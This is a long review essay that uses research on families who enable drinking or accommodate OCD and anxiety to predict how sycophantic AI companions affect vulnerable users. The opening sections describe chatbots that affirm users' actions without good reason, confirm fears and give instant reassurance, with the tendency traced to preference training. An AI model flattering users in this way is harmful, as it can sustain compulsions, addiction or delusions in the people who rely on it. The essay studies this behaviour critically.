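# Enabling and codependency research as a guide to sycophantic AI companions

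## How helpful support can sustain a problem, and what this predicts for AI

People enable a harmful habit in someone close to them when they make it easier to continue or soften its consequences, whatever their intention. The idea comes from work with the families of people who drink heavily or use drugs. Psychologists who treat anxiety describe a similar pattern. A parent who calms a child's fear in the moment, or a husband who answers the same worried question every evening, can help keep the fear going. Many of the people studied have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition in which intrusive fears drive repeated acts such as washing and checking.

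Since 2025, clinicians and AI researchers have applied this reasoning to chatbots. Companies train chatbots partly on what people approve of, and people use them for comfort and personal advice as well as for work. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship, whether or not the company sells it as a companion. Clinicians and researchers worry most about vulnerable users, people whose addiction, OCD, psychosis or isolation makes affirming replies riskier than usual. Research on families suggests what may happen to these users, but chatbots differ from relatives in ways that could make those predictions wrong.

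### Three clinical ideas

In the stock example of enabling, a man is too hungover to work, and his wife calls his employer to say he has flu. Healthwise's *Enabling behavior*, an information page for patients, lists calling in sick alongside making excuses and paying legal fees, all of which spare the drinker a consequence. Help counts as enabling whatever the motive, but the motive matters a good deal to the families. According to *I Have Been Told That I Am an Enabler*, an advice page for parents, many of them hear the word as an accusation that they caused the drug use.

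Accommodation means the changes relatives make to spare a person anxiety. For example, a father orders for his daughter in restaurants because she dreads talking to strangers. *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety* (Aaron, Conran and Kiel, 2026) lists speaking for the child as a common form, along with giving reassurance, staying close to avoid separations and helping the child avoid social events. Accommodation is common among relatives of people with OCD. A review, *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, reports that more than 88% of them do it, most of them every day.

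Codependency is a disputed label for organising one's life and self-worth around caring for or controlling a troubled person. For example, someone might be called codependent if they cancel every plan in case their partner drinks, and feel useless in the weeks when the partner is well. Codependency is not an official diagnosis. The Carlat Report, a psychiatry newsletter, describes how the addiction field has come to view the term less favourably, and quotes one specialist who calls it pejorative because it implies that someone else is at fault.

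Enabling and accommodation are things a person does, while codependency is a claim about what a person is like, and either can occur without the other. People often confuse them, and Healthwise notes that some call enabling relatives "codependent". A brother who once phones in sick for a drinker has enabled him but need not be codependent. A wife who organizes her life around stopping her husband's drinking may fit the label even if she pours every bottle down the sink instead of enabling him. Rotunda and Doman (2001), in *Partner enabling of substance use disorders*, contrast enabling and codependency as separate constructs. Enabling and accommodation are harder to separate. Enabling protects a habit from its consequences and accommodation protects a person from anxiety, but the same act can do both, and some studies of eating disorders measure them together.

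### A loop with two sides

In negative reinforcement, a behaviour becomes stronger because it removes something unpleasant. "Negative" refers to the removal, not to punishment. For example, a driver who fastens a seat belt to stop the warning chime will reach for the belt sooner next time. In a family, negative reinforcement can affect two people, because each has something unpleasant to get rid of.

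*Case report*, an account of treatment for an adolescent with autism and OCD, includes a sample dialogue that shows how reassurance can sustain a problem. When Alex is upset, Alex's mother says that it will be OK. Alex sometimes feels better, but not for long, and then the questions start again. When Alex becomes afraid and asks, the answer lowers the fear, and that relief makes Alex more likely to ask next time. Answering also ended the mother's discomfort at seeing her child suffer, which makes her more likely to answer again. Meanwhile, neither of them finds out what would have happened without an answer, so the fear stays untested.

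The helper's side gets less attention, but there is decent evidence for it. Halldorsson, Salkovskis and colleagues (2015), in *I Do Not Know What Else To Do*, point out that accommodating can lower the caregiver's distress and prevent anger or criticism. They interviewed ten caregivers, all of whom faced frequent requests for reassurance, and eight thought that reassurance was unhelpful and bad for the long-term course of the OCD. Kobori, Salkovskis and colleagues (2017), in *Carer's Perception of and Reaction to Reassurance Seeking in Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, gave questionnaires to 42 people with OCD and their carers. Both groups knew that reassurance works only for a while, and the carers correctly expected the sufferer to feel much worse after a refusal. Insight alone therefore does not break the cycle, because the relief is immediate and the harm comes later.

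Helping a drinker can also shield him from the consequences of drinking. Suppose a man who drank all weekend cannot face work on Monday. He is ill and frightened for his job, so he asks his wife to ring his manager. When she does, his dread lifts. Hers lifts too, since the household needs his wage and she has avoided a quarrel. At the next hangover he is quicker to ask and she needs less persuading, the same pattern as with Alex and the mother. But the call may also have spared him a warning from his manager that might have made drinking the next weekend less attractive. That effect is uncertain, because a man who loses his job may also drink more.

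Real families are more complicated than the example. *Alcohol and fatal life trajectories in Russia* draws on interviews with the relatives of Russian men who died early. Two widows had made excuses at their husbands' workplaces, and nine of the relatives had given money for strong alcohol or substitutes for it. One woman had always tried to avoid arguments, and another told her husband to come home to drink, to keep him out of trouble. But most often, relatives tried to control the drinking by refusing money, pouring alcohol away or setting limits, which had little effect. Because these are recollections after a death, they cannot show that the excuses prolonged anyone's drinking. They also don't support the view that firmness would have stopped it.

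### From one relationship to many users

In AI research, sycophancy means a system's tendency to affirm the user's views, actions or self-image without good reason. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says they think they did something wrong, and a model that replies that their actions make sense. The reply is sycophantic even though it contradicts the user's stated belief, because it tells them what they hoped to hear. The researchers tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did.

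Preference training probably produces much of this. The company adjusts a language model towards replies that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate more highly. For example, a user might announce a plan to quit a job with no savings. One reply asks about the rent and another applauds the user's courage. If raters even slightly prefer the applause, training rewards it and the model applauds more. Raters do seem to prefer it. In two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 1,604 participants in total, people rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. *Position* (2026) describes the result as a confusion between empathic support and endorsement, in which a model that ought to comfort a frightened person instead confirms their fear. The causal link to training is still a hypothesis, and *Characterizing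 the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, presents it as one.

The comparison with families is therefore structural, since families and models learn in different ways. A wife learns over months or years with one husband to ring his employer, because ringing relieves her own dread. A model learns to affirm users during training, from many people's ratings, so it already has the tendency when it first talks to a new user. Most of those raters were presumably not in the middle of an OCD episode or a relapse, so a reply that suits the average rater can be wrong for a user who is.

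*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains how reassurance from AI could interfere with treatment. In the standard therapy for OCD, patients face a feared situation without their usual rituals and learn that the disaster does not happen. The therapy requires some discomfort, delay and uncertainty, which the paper calls therapeutic friction. Relatives provide this friction unintentionally when they get tired, hesitate or refuse to answer, and a therapist can recruit them into the treatment. A chatbot, by contrast, answers in seconds, and patients can rephrase the question until the answer addresses their exact doubt. The paper notes that the problem is not unique to AI, because a person who answered instantly and without limit would do the same damage. It also notes that, as of September 2026, no study had tested whether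 reassurance from AI weakens the learning that therapy depends on.

A company can also retrain a model and improve or worsen its behaviour towards every user at once, which no family therapist can do. Because of such changes, two patients who use the same product in the same month may receive quite different support.

### Six predictions

If chatbots play the same role as the relative, the family research implies six predictions. The human evidence behind them is uneven, and any of them could be wrong.

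1. Relief comes now and a worse problem comes later. Aaron and colleagues followed 138 children and found that accommodation at age four predicted anxiety at five, after they allowed for anxiety at four. But mothers rated both, and the arrow may also point the other way. Bertelsen, Himle and Håland (2022), in *Bidirectional Relationship Between Family Accommodation and Youth Anxiety During Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment*, measured 73 anxious adolescents over ten sessions. More accommodation at one session went with more anxiety at the next (a standardised effect of 0.11), while more anxiety went with more accommodation afterwards, and that effect was twice as large (0.23). The researchers had expected the reverse. All the families were in treatment that was trying to reduce accommodation, so untreated families may differ. The prediction would fail if symptoms always moved first. For AI it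 would fail if people who received reassuring replies came back to the same worry no sooner, and were no worse months later, than people who received neutral ones.

2. Accommodation grows as the relationship lengthens. Halldorsson and colleagues report from clinical experience that the sufferer's need for help escalates. A parent quoted in *Intervention for school anxiety and absenteeism in children (ISAAC)*, a project on school avoidance, remembers accommodating heavily in the hope that comfort would restore the child's confidence, and watching her drop one activity after another. That is thin support, since a worsening illness would look the same. With AI there is a further difficulty. The company ordinarily fixes the model's learned settings before release, so any growth has to come from stored memories, from the pull of a long conversation or from a user who asks more often. If the rate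 of unwarranted affirmation were the same in the hundredth conversation as in the first, the prediction would be wrong, however high the rate.

3. The same reply helps one person and harms another, depending on its function. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, separate two requests that can sound alike. A person who seeks support wants help to cope with distress. A person caught in reassurance seeking wants certainty that they are safe from harm, and asks for it repeatedly. "You'll be fine" may settle someone before an exam and feed a compulsion in someone who has asked thirty times since breakfast. Three of the ten caregivers interviewed in 2015 had noticed this themselves: reassurance helped other people and not those with OCD. Two studies of children point the same way without quite proving it. In the study by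 Aaron and colleagues, accommodation predicted later anxiety most strongly in children who were fearful in mild situations. Weeks, Sakmar and colleagues (2023), in *Family Accommodation and Separation Anxiety*, found a link with separation anxiety about twice as steep in less securely attached children, though they measured everything at one time and found no such difference for other kinds of anxiety. Both results concern who receives the help. Neither tested what the help was for.

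*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users credited its validation with saving their lives, and that users often became dependent on its agreeable replies. Telling such cases apart requires functional assessment, which means working out what a behaviour does for a person by recording what comes before and after it. Zaboski and colleagues propose the decisive test, which is whether ratings of function predict treatment outcome better than the number of queries and the hours of use do. If they don't, the prediction that function matters more than amount of use fails.

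4. The accommodating source displaces people who would push back. The reasoning is simple enough: friends object and get bored, so a source that does neither becomes the easier place to go. Family studies bear on this only indirectly, and the better tests come from AI research. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an affirming AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking a side, which separates the effect of affirmation from the effect of having a chatbot at all. Evidence against displacement would be users of affirming systems who kept up as much contact with candid friends as everyone else. It would also count against it if isolation came first and did not deepen afterwards.

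5. Withdrawing accommodation brings protest first and improvement later. The protest is well attested. Mothers who refuse to accommodate report more anger and distress in the child, according to *Frequency and Correlates of Fathers' Accommodation in Pediatric Anxiety Disorders*, and children say that accommodation makes them less anxious and that they want it to go on. Halldorsson and Salkovskis liken abrupt refusal to turning off the water on a compulsive washer. The second half carries the weight, because protest on its own could simply mean that someone has taken away something useful. Zaboski and colleagues suggest a randomised trial that adds limits on AI reassurance to standard OCD therapy; no extra benefit would count against the prediction. So would distress that never subsided. Researchers would also have to watch where people go, since a user who loses one source of reassurance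 can open another chatbot, search the web or ask a sister.

6. The helper's own needs drive the pattern. In *Mother–Father Distress, Accommodation, and Child Eating Disorder Behaviors*, more distressed parents did more accommodating and enabling, and those who did more saw worse symptoms in the child a year later. Not everything fits. Kobori and colleagues found that how often carers gave reassurance was related to how carefully the sufferer sought it, which suggests that a skilled asker can draw it out of almost anyone. In families the prediction would fail if calm relatives accommodated as much as distressed ones with equally ill children. A language model has no quarrel to dread and no wage to protect, so the nearest counterpart is the company's interest in good ratings and returning customers. If a model whose developer gained nothing from either were just as sycophantic, need would not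 be the explanation, and the habit could persist with nobody in the helper's chair who wants anything from it.

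## Partners of people with drinking problems

In the 1940s and early 1950s, most writers on the wives of heavy drinkers took a harsh view of what these women got out of helping. *Patterns of Drinking and Level of Adaptive Functioning in Young Alcoholic Families* (O'Donnell, 1989), a thesis that reviews the literature, calls this view the "disturbed person" hypothesis. On this view, a woman with deep unconscious needs picked a weak man so that she could dominate him. Her troubles came before the marriage and his drinking, and she presumably had something to lose if he recovered.

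The sociologist Joan Jackson objected in 1954 that this got the timing wrong. Researchers had met these wives when their husbands' alcoholism was already advanced, and had assumed that the wives' problems had always been there. Jackson took verbatim notes at a wives' group's meetings for three years and came to think that the women were reacting in similar ways to similar strain. She described seven stages through which families adjusted to the drinking. *Fire in the Family* (2005), a history of the field, dates the modern understanding of addiction and the family from her article. In *Stage Seven* (1955), written for the magazine of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), Jackson told the story through one composite family, which declines through alcoholism and recovers through AA. Her material came from wives of AA members, so families whose drinker never joined may have adjusted differently. In 1960,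 Edwin Lemert looked for the seven stages in families he found mostly through courts, probation officers and welfare workers, but he could not distinguish the stages. He also noticed that the same action could mean different things in different families.

The stress view has held up better than the stages. *The Role of the Family in Alcohol Use Disorder Recovery for Adults* (McCrady and Flanagan, 2021) reports that when Rudolf Moos and colleagues compared families two years after the husband's treatment, wives of men in recovery were less depressed and anxious than wives of men who had relapsed. If a fixed personality disorder caused the wives' distress, it should not lift when their husbands stop drinking. However, the comparison can't rule out that a wife's depression contributed to the relapse. Not all these spouses are unwell, either. *Alcohol use and spousal mental distress in a population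 sample* cites one study in which wives of alcohol abusers had three times the usual risk of mood disorders, and another that found no raised risk of psychiatric disorder.

### Drinking as part of how a family works

From the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Peter Steinglass and his colleagues studied what purpose drinking served in families. Family-systems theory treats a family as a group of people whose habits sustain one another. Steinglass claimed that in some families drinking is one of those habits, and that it steadies relationships even while it harms the drinker.

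Suppose a couple cannot talk about anything painful when sober. One of them drinks, the mood shifts, and they have the conversation or the row they had been avoiding. The tension drops for the evening, and the relief rewards the drinking. By the weekend the old problem has returned and the drinking starts again. This account differs from the disturbed-person hypothesis because it doesn't require anyone to want the drinking to continue.

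The first evidence came from a hospital research ward where volunteers could buy up to a quart of spirits a day from a machine for two weeks. O'Donnell describes a father and son, both alcoholic, who took part together. When sober, they slept at opposite ends of the ward, and the son abused his father in therapy sessions. While drinking, they became affectionate and took turns looking after whoever was drunker, but the affection ended when the alcohol stopped. Steinglass's team later watched ten married couples in a home-like ward, and each had one way of behaving when sober and another when drunk. One couple was distant and sexually inhibited until they drank, while another was polite when sober and savage when drunk. These were clinicians' impressions of a few desperate volunteers, with no statistics.

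Other researchers then tested the claim in the laboratory, with conflicting results. Frankenstein and colleagues gave the drinker in each of eight couples enough alcohol to reach a blood level of about 0.10%, then asked the couple to discuss their problems. The other spouse spoke more positively than when the drinker was sober, but the study had no comparison group. Jacob and Krahn compared 38 couples in which the husband was alcoholic with 35 in which he was depressed and 34 in which he was a social drinker. Alcohol made couples in all three groups both more positive and more negative, and those with an alcoholic husband became especially negative.

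Part of the answer may be that drinkers differ in how and where they drink. Jacob and colleagues examined 27 families and found that heavier drinking was associated with happier wives when the man drank steadily, but not when he drank in binges. Dunn and colleagues followed eight steady drinkers daily for three months. More drinking was associated with higher marital satisfaction for two of the three men who clearly drank at home, but with lower satisfaction for all four who drank elsewhere. Preliminary results from 58 more drinkers were in the same direction. O'Donnell's own comparison of binge and steady drinkers, in young families outside clinics, only partly replicated the earlier differences.

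So the systems claim holds only in a narrow form. Some marriages seem to go better while the husband drinks steadily at home, which gives the wife less reason to object. None of these studies showed that her not objecting kept him drinking. The review *Family system variables in alcoholism* (1984) had already concluded that simple models of a typical alcoholic family were no longer adequate.

### Measuring enabling

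To test whether partners help sustain a drinking problem, researchers need to measure what the partners do. In *Enabling behavior in a clinical sample of alcohol-dependent clients and their partners*, Rotunda, West and O'Farrell (2004) used the Behavioral Enabling Scale, which both partners filled in for each of 42 couples enrolled in a couples counselling programme. The drinkers were 29 men and 13 women. Drinkers and partners both averaged about 44 years old, and the couples had lived together for an average of 13 years. The fullest account for general readers is The Hospitalist's *Treating Alcoholism Is a Family Affair*.

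The behaviour part of the scale has 20 items. For each, the respondent marks how often the partner did it over the past year, from "never" to "very often". These are the shares of partners who admitted to a behaviour at least "sometimes":

| Behaviour | Partners |
|---|---|
| Lied or made excuses to family or friends | 69% |
| Did the drinker's neglected chores | 69% |
| Threatened to separate, then did not | 67% |
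| Changed or cancelled family plans because of the drinking | 49% |
| Made excuses for the drinker's behaviour | 44% |
| Gave money for alcohol, or drank in the drinker's presence | 30% |

Only one partner denied all 20 behaviours. When asked about the whole relationship rather than a shorter period, most partners and most drinkers reported that the partner had drunk or used drugs with the drinker.

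A separate part of the scale covers beliefs. The partner rates statements such as "My partner can't get along without my help". Others express a duty to take on more at home when the drinker is under stress, to shield the drinker from the consequences of drinking, or to do whatever it takes to hold the relationship together. Rotunda and colleagues found that partners who held particular beliefs about the relationship tended to have higher enabling scores, and they proposed those beliefs as targets for therapy. The beliefs may produce the behaviour, but the reverse is also possible. Someone who has spent ten years covering for a husband may come to believe, perhaps correctly by then, that he could not manage alone.

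Clinicians can use the answers as a starting point for a functional assessment. Suppose a wife marks "often" for threatening to leave and her husband marks "never". The clinician can ask each of them about the last time it happened, including what he had done that day, what she said and what he did next. The threats are helping if he stops drinking for a week after each one, but probably not if he storms out to a bar. The Hospitalist advises clinicians to use this approach to identify which of a spouse's actions reinforce drinking and which support recovery, to check the spouse for depression, and to tell the spouse what is already going well. Thomas, Yoshioka and Ager (1996), in *Spouse Enabling of Alcohol Abuse*, used a similar assessment with spouses whose partners refused treatment, and reported results for two cases.

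For twenty years nobody had checked the scale's statistical properties in any country, according to Baptista, Constant and colleagues (2024), in *The Translated and Adapted Brazilian Version of the Behavioral Enabling Scale*. They analysed answers from 400 relatives of drug and alcohol users who had called a Brazilian helpline. Of these, 366 were women and 234 were mothers. The researchers dropped two items that applied only to spouses and three that fitted poorly, which left 15. The answers fell into six groups, or factors:

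- Passive behaviour, such as nursing a hangover or cancelling a family event.
- Personal relationships, which covers hiding the drug use from relatives and employers.
- Criminal consequences, such as paying bail.
- Minimisation, such as assuring the user that the habit is not that bad.
- Active behaviour, such as using drugs together.
- Responsibility for use, which includes giving money and taking over the user's tasks.

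Baptista and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76 in one half of the sample and 0.79 in the other. Alpha runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely answers to different items go together, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. The separate factors were less consistent, with three of the six falling below 0.70 on a related measure, and the researchers acknowledge that some results were at the limits of what is acceptable. They have not yet tested whether a relative who takes the scale twice gets a similar score. Even a consistent scale may not measure what it is meant to. Cleaning up vomit and caring for someone who is hungover both count as enabling on this scale, whether or not they affect later drinking.

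On a scale where 1 means "never" and 2 means "rarely", no factor averaged above 2.2 in the half of the sample for which the researchers give averages. Minimisation had the lowest average, 1.1. A chatbot cannot clean up after anyone or do the school run, but it can draft an excuse to a manager, and it can very easily tell a user that the drinking is not that bad. Minimisation is the closest of these behaviours to sycophancy, but the relatives hardly ever reported it, so research on families offers little evidence about its effects.

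### Does enabling keep the drinking going?

Enabling scores and heavy drinking would rise together even if enabling had no effect, because some items describe responses to drinking or its consequences. A wife cannot take over chores "because he was drinking" unless he was drinking, and she cannot bail him out unless he has been arrested. To separate cause from consequence, researchers would have to measure both enabling and drinking repeatedly and see which changes first, as Bertelsen and colleagues did in their research on anxious teenagers. Neither Rotunda and colleagues nor Baptista and colleagues followed anyone over time. Rotunda and Doman, who reviewed the empirical studies of enabling in 2001, said only that partners' responses "may in turn affect" drinking or drug use.

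The best newer evidence concerns partners who supply alcohol. Turner, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *The Association Between Intimate Partner Encouragement of Alcohol Use and Alcohol Use*, studied 80 women, aged about 24 on average, who had been in the juvenile justice system as girls. Each woman rated how much her partner approved of her drinking and how often the partner bought her alcohol, offered it, kept a supply at home or urged her to get drunk. About six months later, the women reported how often they had been drinking. Their rate of drinking was 109% higher for each standard deviation of extra encouragement. The researchers adjusted for how much each woman drank in adolescence and at the time she rated her partner, so the result does not simply reflect heavy drinkers having encouraging partners.

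This is still one small study of an unusual group. The researchers began with 11 questions about encouragement and cut them to five, partly because the answers were not consistent with one another. They also did not adjust for the partner's own drinking. A man who drinks every night will keep beer in the fridge, and drinking with him may affect his partner more than the beer he buys. McCrady and Flanagan cite a meta-analysis of 17 studies and 10,553 couples, which suggests that each partner's drinking influences the other's. The effects were modest, at 0.19 from women to men and 0.12 from men to women on a standardised scale.

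The enabling scale includes buying alcohol and joining in the drinking, but these are very different from phoning an employer to cover for the drinker. There is much less evidence that covering up prolongs drinking. *Factors that facilitate treatment uptake for women with alcohol use disorders*, a review of treatment for women, describes a study by Calkins and Brock of 59 outpatients at a free clinic in Nebraska. They concluded that some well-meant support from partners might make drinking more likely, by enabling it and helping the drinker avoid the consequences. McCrady and Flanagan include letting the drinker meet the natural consequences of drinking among the family behaviours that encourage change. However, the trials that train relatives to do this also teach them several other skills, so the trials cannot show how much it contributes.

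According to McCrady and Flanagan, studies of coping find that drinkers do better when partners cut back on negative or controlling behaviour that sets off drinking, talk in a supportive and problem-solving way, reward changes, share enjoyable activities and drink less themselves. Relapse is associated with negative attitudes, emotional reactions and a low tolerance for distress. Some of the causation could run the other way, since it is easier to be warm to a husband who is getting better. But the findings count against the idea that partners should be colder to avoid enabling.

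Most spouses have tried firmness anyway. *Understanding Coping Among Spouses of Persons With Alcohol Use Disorder* surveyed 50 spouses at a hospital addiction unit. Of these, 36 had often refused the drinker money, 33 had often set limits, such as banning heavy-drinking friends from the house, and 31 had often pleaded. The relatives of the Russian men who died early had mostly tried control too. Neither group fits the stereotype of the passive enabler. However, the survey would have missed spouses whose firmness worked early on, because they would not have been at an addiction unit.

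Arguing may also do harm. *Drinking to Cope Mediates the Association between Dyadic Conflict and Drinking Behavior* cites a daily diary study in which conflict between partners predicted more drinking the next day, particularly among women. A husband who avoids an argument about his wife's wine may be enabling her, or he may be sparing her a conflict that would lead her to drink more.

It is fairly plausible that partners help keep a drinking habit going when they supply alcohol or drink with the drinker, and some longitudinal evidence supports this. The same claim about excuses, chores and cancelled plans remains a reasonable guess. Heavy drinking certainly produces these behaviours, but researchers have hardly tested whether they then prolong the drinking. Anyone who argues from drinkers' families that a soothing chatbot will prolong an addiction is relying on this weaker evidence.

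### Blame and danger

In The Hospitalist's article, a woman whose husband is entering hospital to detox tells the nurse that people call her an enabler. She asks what she is supposed to do when he drinks, since he would hit her if she tried to take the bottle and becomes aggressive when she doesn't give him what he wants. According to the article, the stakes are even higher when the drinker is the main earner. For a woman in that position, handing over money may be the safest option that evening.

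Her case is not rare. McCrady and Flanagan report high rates of violence in couples where either partner has an alcohol use disorder, and note that the violence usually goes both ways. They also describe a framework by Jim Orford and colleagues, which builds on Jackson's work and treats relatives as ordinary people coping with long-lasting stress, some more effectively than others. Critics who share this view object that calling a sensible response to danger or poverty "enabling" counts it as a cause of the problem. The label has also been applied mainly to women, and Baptista and colleagues, whose callers were nine-tenths female, warn against making women responsible for men's drug use.

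The evidence makes the unfairness worse. Baptista and colleagues cite a study in which female relatives tended to give money, take the user in to prevent homelessness or jail, or make empty threats to leave. Male relatives more often supplied the drugs and used them too. There is little evidence against what the women did, apart from giving money. The most evidence is against supplying drugs and joining in, and in the study by Turner and colleagues, 94% of the partners whose sex was recorded were men.

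Behavioural researchers reply that they can study what an act does without blaming the person who does it. The scale partly supports them, because its behaviour items record what a partner did but not why. Similarly, a seat-belt chime reinforces buckling up, but nobody holds it responsible. But when a therapist asks a wife to change, she has to live with the results, and she may still have to do all the work even if the description of her behaviour doesn't blame her.

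The reply is convincing only if the assessment covers both people. A clinician who records that a woman gave her partner money and the partner then drank also needs to record that the night passed without violence. Until she has another way to be safe, advising her to stop paying could get her hurt. This defence applies only to people who can be hit or evicted, so the developer of a chatbot that goes along with a drinker cannot use it.

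## Families who accommodate obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety

Researchers know more about families who accommodate anxiety than about relatives who cover for a drinker. Since the 1990s, they have compared relatives' behaviour with patients' symptoms in dozens of studies. One team has also run a randomised trial that treated anxious children by training only their parents.

Much of this research concerns OCD, which involves intrusive thoughts, called obsessions, and repeated physical or mental acts, called compulsions. A woman who imagines her house burning down may check the oven ten times, or she may picture the switch in the off position until she feels calmer. Di Vincenzo, Demaria and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric obsessive–compulsive disorder as a developmental disorder of cognitive–emotional control*, estimate that OCD affects 0.8 to 1% of children and adolescents and begins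 at around age ten on average.

Almost everyone has unpleasant intrusive thoughts. According to *Understanding why people with OCD do what they do*, a guide for therapists (Philpot, Thwaites and Freeston, 2022), these thoughts become a problem when someone takes them as a sign of danger that they are responsible for preventing. A man who fears germs washes his hands for three minutes and feels better. When the thought returns, it seems more important, and he washes for five minutes, then ten. Asking a relative for reassurance can serve the same purpose, and the relative doesn't have to answer. A man might tell his wife that he shut the front door and didn't check it, then take her silence to mean that all is well.

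### What an early answer prevents

Hermida Barros's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Avances en el Trastorno Obsesivo-Compulsivo infantil y adolescente*, describes cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with exposure and response prevention as the first-choice psychological treatment for OCD. Exposure means facing the fear, and response prevention means not performing the compulsion afterwards. A girl who fears contamination might touch a door handle and then eat a biscuit without washing her hands. She would also agree not to ask her mother whether she is going to be ill, because the answer would serve the same purpose as washing.

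One influential explanation of why this works is inhibitory learning. On this account, exposure teaches the girl to associate door handles with nothing happening, and this new association competes with her old one between door handles and illness. Because the old association survives, the fear can return in a new place or after a long gap, so therapists ask patients to practise in many settings.

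The new association forms best when the outcome surprises the patient, which psychologists call expectancy violation. Before the girl touches the handle, the therapist asks what she thinks will happen and how likely it is. She might say that there is an 80% chance she will be sick by tomorrow night. The next night she compares the prediction with what happened. A simple learning rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in the 1970s, shows why the size of the surprise matters:

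change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what the person expected)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.25. The girl expected an 80% chance of illness and stayed well, which counts as 0%, so her expectation falls by a quarter of the difference, or 20 points, to 60%. Now suppose she first asks her mother, who says the handle is clean. While she believes that answer, her expectation drops to 10%. When she then touches the handle and stays well, the rule gives a change of only 2.5 points, so the next time she meets a door handle without her mother, she still expects illness at 77.5%. She has learned that handles are safe when her mother says so. The numbers are invented, but they show why the timing of an answer matters. The mother was right, but because she answered before the girl touched the handle, the girl lost the chance to find out for herself.

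Direct evidence that reassurance works this way is more limited. Philpot and colleagues cite research in which people with OCD who sought reassurance more intensely felt more anxious and less reassured, but people with worse OCD would probably both seek more reassurance and feel this way. *Therapists' beliefs about excessive reassurance seeking and helping manage it* (2023) summarises an Oxford research project that compared receiving reassurance with checking. Both let people hand over responsibility and led them to reconsider the threat and how uncertain they were. People seemed to have trouble judging how certain an answer was, which hearing it again may not solve. The project found little sign that they kept asking because they distrusted their memory of the answer.

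### Measuring accommodation

The standard measure is the Family Accommodation Scale, which has several versions. A clinician can interview the relative using 12 or 13 items, or a parent can fill in a 12-item form. There are also 19-item versions for the relative and for the patient. Some versions cover the past week and others the past month.

The relatives' version of *The Family Accommodation Scale for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (Pinto, Van Noppen and Calvocoressi, 2012) has two parts. The relative first marks which obsessions and compulsions the patient has, as far as they know, and then reports how they have changed their own behaviour or routines because of the OCD. This order is useful because a father who has just ticked "checking" is more likely to remember that he waits in the car every morning while his son goes back to the front door.

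A related scale covers anxiety in general. In the study by Aaron and colleagues, mothers answered nine questions about how often they accommodated, such as "Have you modified your family's routine because of your child's symptoms?" Answers range from 0 ("never") to 4 ("daily"). Another item covers the distress that accommodating causes the family, and three cover how the child reacts when the parent doesn't accommodate.

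A clinician can use the answers to begin a functional assessment, as with drinkers' partners, but here the assessment also needs to cover what the patient feared. Philpot and colleagues advise therapists to imagine sharing the patient's belief and work out everything they would do to prevent the disaster. This can reveal habits that a family no longer notices. They also warn that a patient who gives up one safety habit may replace it with a less visible one.

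Pellegrini, Tardivo and colleagues (2025), in *Pooled frequency meta-analysis of family-accommodation (FA) in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD)*, combined 39 studies with 3,666 caregivers. About 93% of caregivers accommodated at least once a week and 48% did so every day, though the daily figure ranged from 15% to 80% between studies. These are the pooled rates for some of the behaviours:

| What the relative did | At least weekly | At least daily |
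|---|---|---|
| Gave reassurance | 65% | 30% |
| Waited for a compulsion to finish | 51% | 22% |
| Held back from things that might trigger symptoms | 44% | 20% |
| Helped the person avoid things | 38% | 15% |
| Took part in compulsions | 37% | 20% |
| Took over the person's responsibilities | 33% | 10% |
| Changed the family's routines | 30% | 8% |

Scores also depend on who does the rating. Hermida Barros converted the versions to a common scale and found that the parent form still gave scores about 7 points higher than the 12-item interview, which has a maximum score of 48. Relatives can also underestimate how much they accommodate. *The Chinese version of the family accommodation scale for obsessive-compulsive disorder self-rated* suggests that some may see accommodation as ordinary support and not report it.

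### Does accommodation make OCD worse?

Families accommodate more when the OCD is more severe. Hermida Barros pooled 55 studies with 4,590 patients and found a moderate correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in severity therefore account for about 18% of the differences in accommodation. An earlier meta-analysis had found a correlation of 0.35.

As with enabling and drinking, the correlation can't show which causes the other, since a boy with worse OCD gives his parents more questions to answer. Something else could also affect both. OCD runs in families, and Pellegrini and colleagues note that relatives of people with OCD tend to be less flexible in their thinking than other people. A mother who shares some of her son's traits might find it easier to go along with his rituals.

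Pellegrini and colleagues argue that accommodation is mainly a by-product of OCD, because therapy for the patient reduces it even when nobody works on it directly. In the analysis by Hermida Barros, accommodation fell at least as much after individual CBT as after CBT that involved the family, and hardly changed in patients who had no active treatment. Pooled evidence from 39 studies with 2,155 patients shows that patients whose families accommodated more at the start did not have worse results, though Di Vincenzo and colleagues say that they do. Adding work with the family has had mixed results. One meta-analysis of 37 studies of children with OCD found that it made no significant difference to symptoms, while another of 16 studies of adults found that family-based therapy worked better than individual therapy.

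This is a serious argument, but it doesn't show that accommodation is harmless. Exposure therapy teaches patients to stop asking for reassurance, so their relatives have fewer questions to answer. Accommodation would then fall during individual therapy even if it had been helping to keep the OCD going. The starting level of accommodation might fail to predict the result of treatment because successful treatment may break the pattern whether families accommodated a lot or a little. Pellegrini and colleagues also found no link between severity and how often families accommodated, but they compared averages from whole studies, and those averages can't differ much when more than nine in ten relatives accommodate every week.

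To find out whether accommodation maintains a problem, researchers need to change what the relatives do and leave the patient alone.

### Why relatives give in

Relatives find it hard to stop giving reassurance, even when they know it does no lasting good. Most of the carers Halldorsson and colleagues interviewed knew this. The Oxford project gave caregivers a task in which they had to withhold reassurance. Caregivers were more likely to struggle if they believed that accommodation is good for the person, or if they had difficulty putting long-term results ahead of immediate ones. The project then developed a single online session for caregivers, with promising early results.

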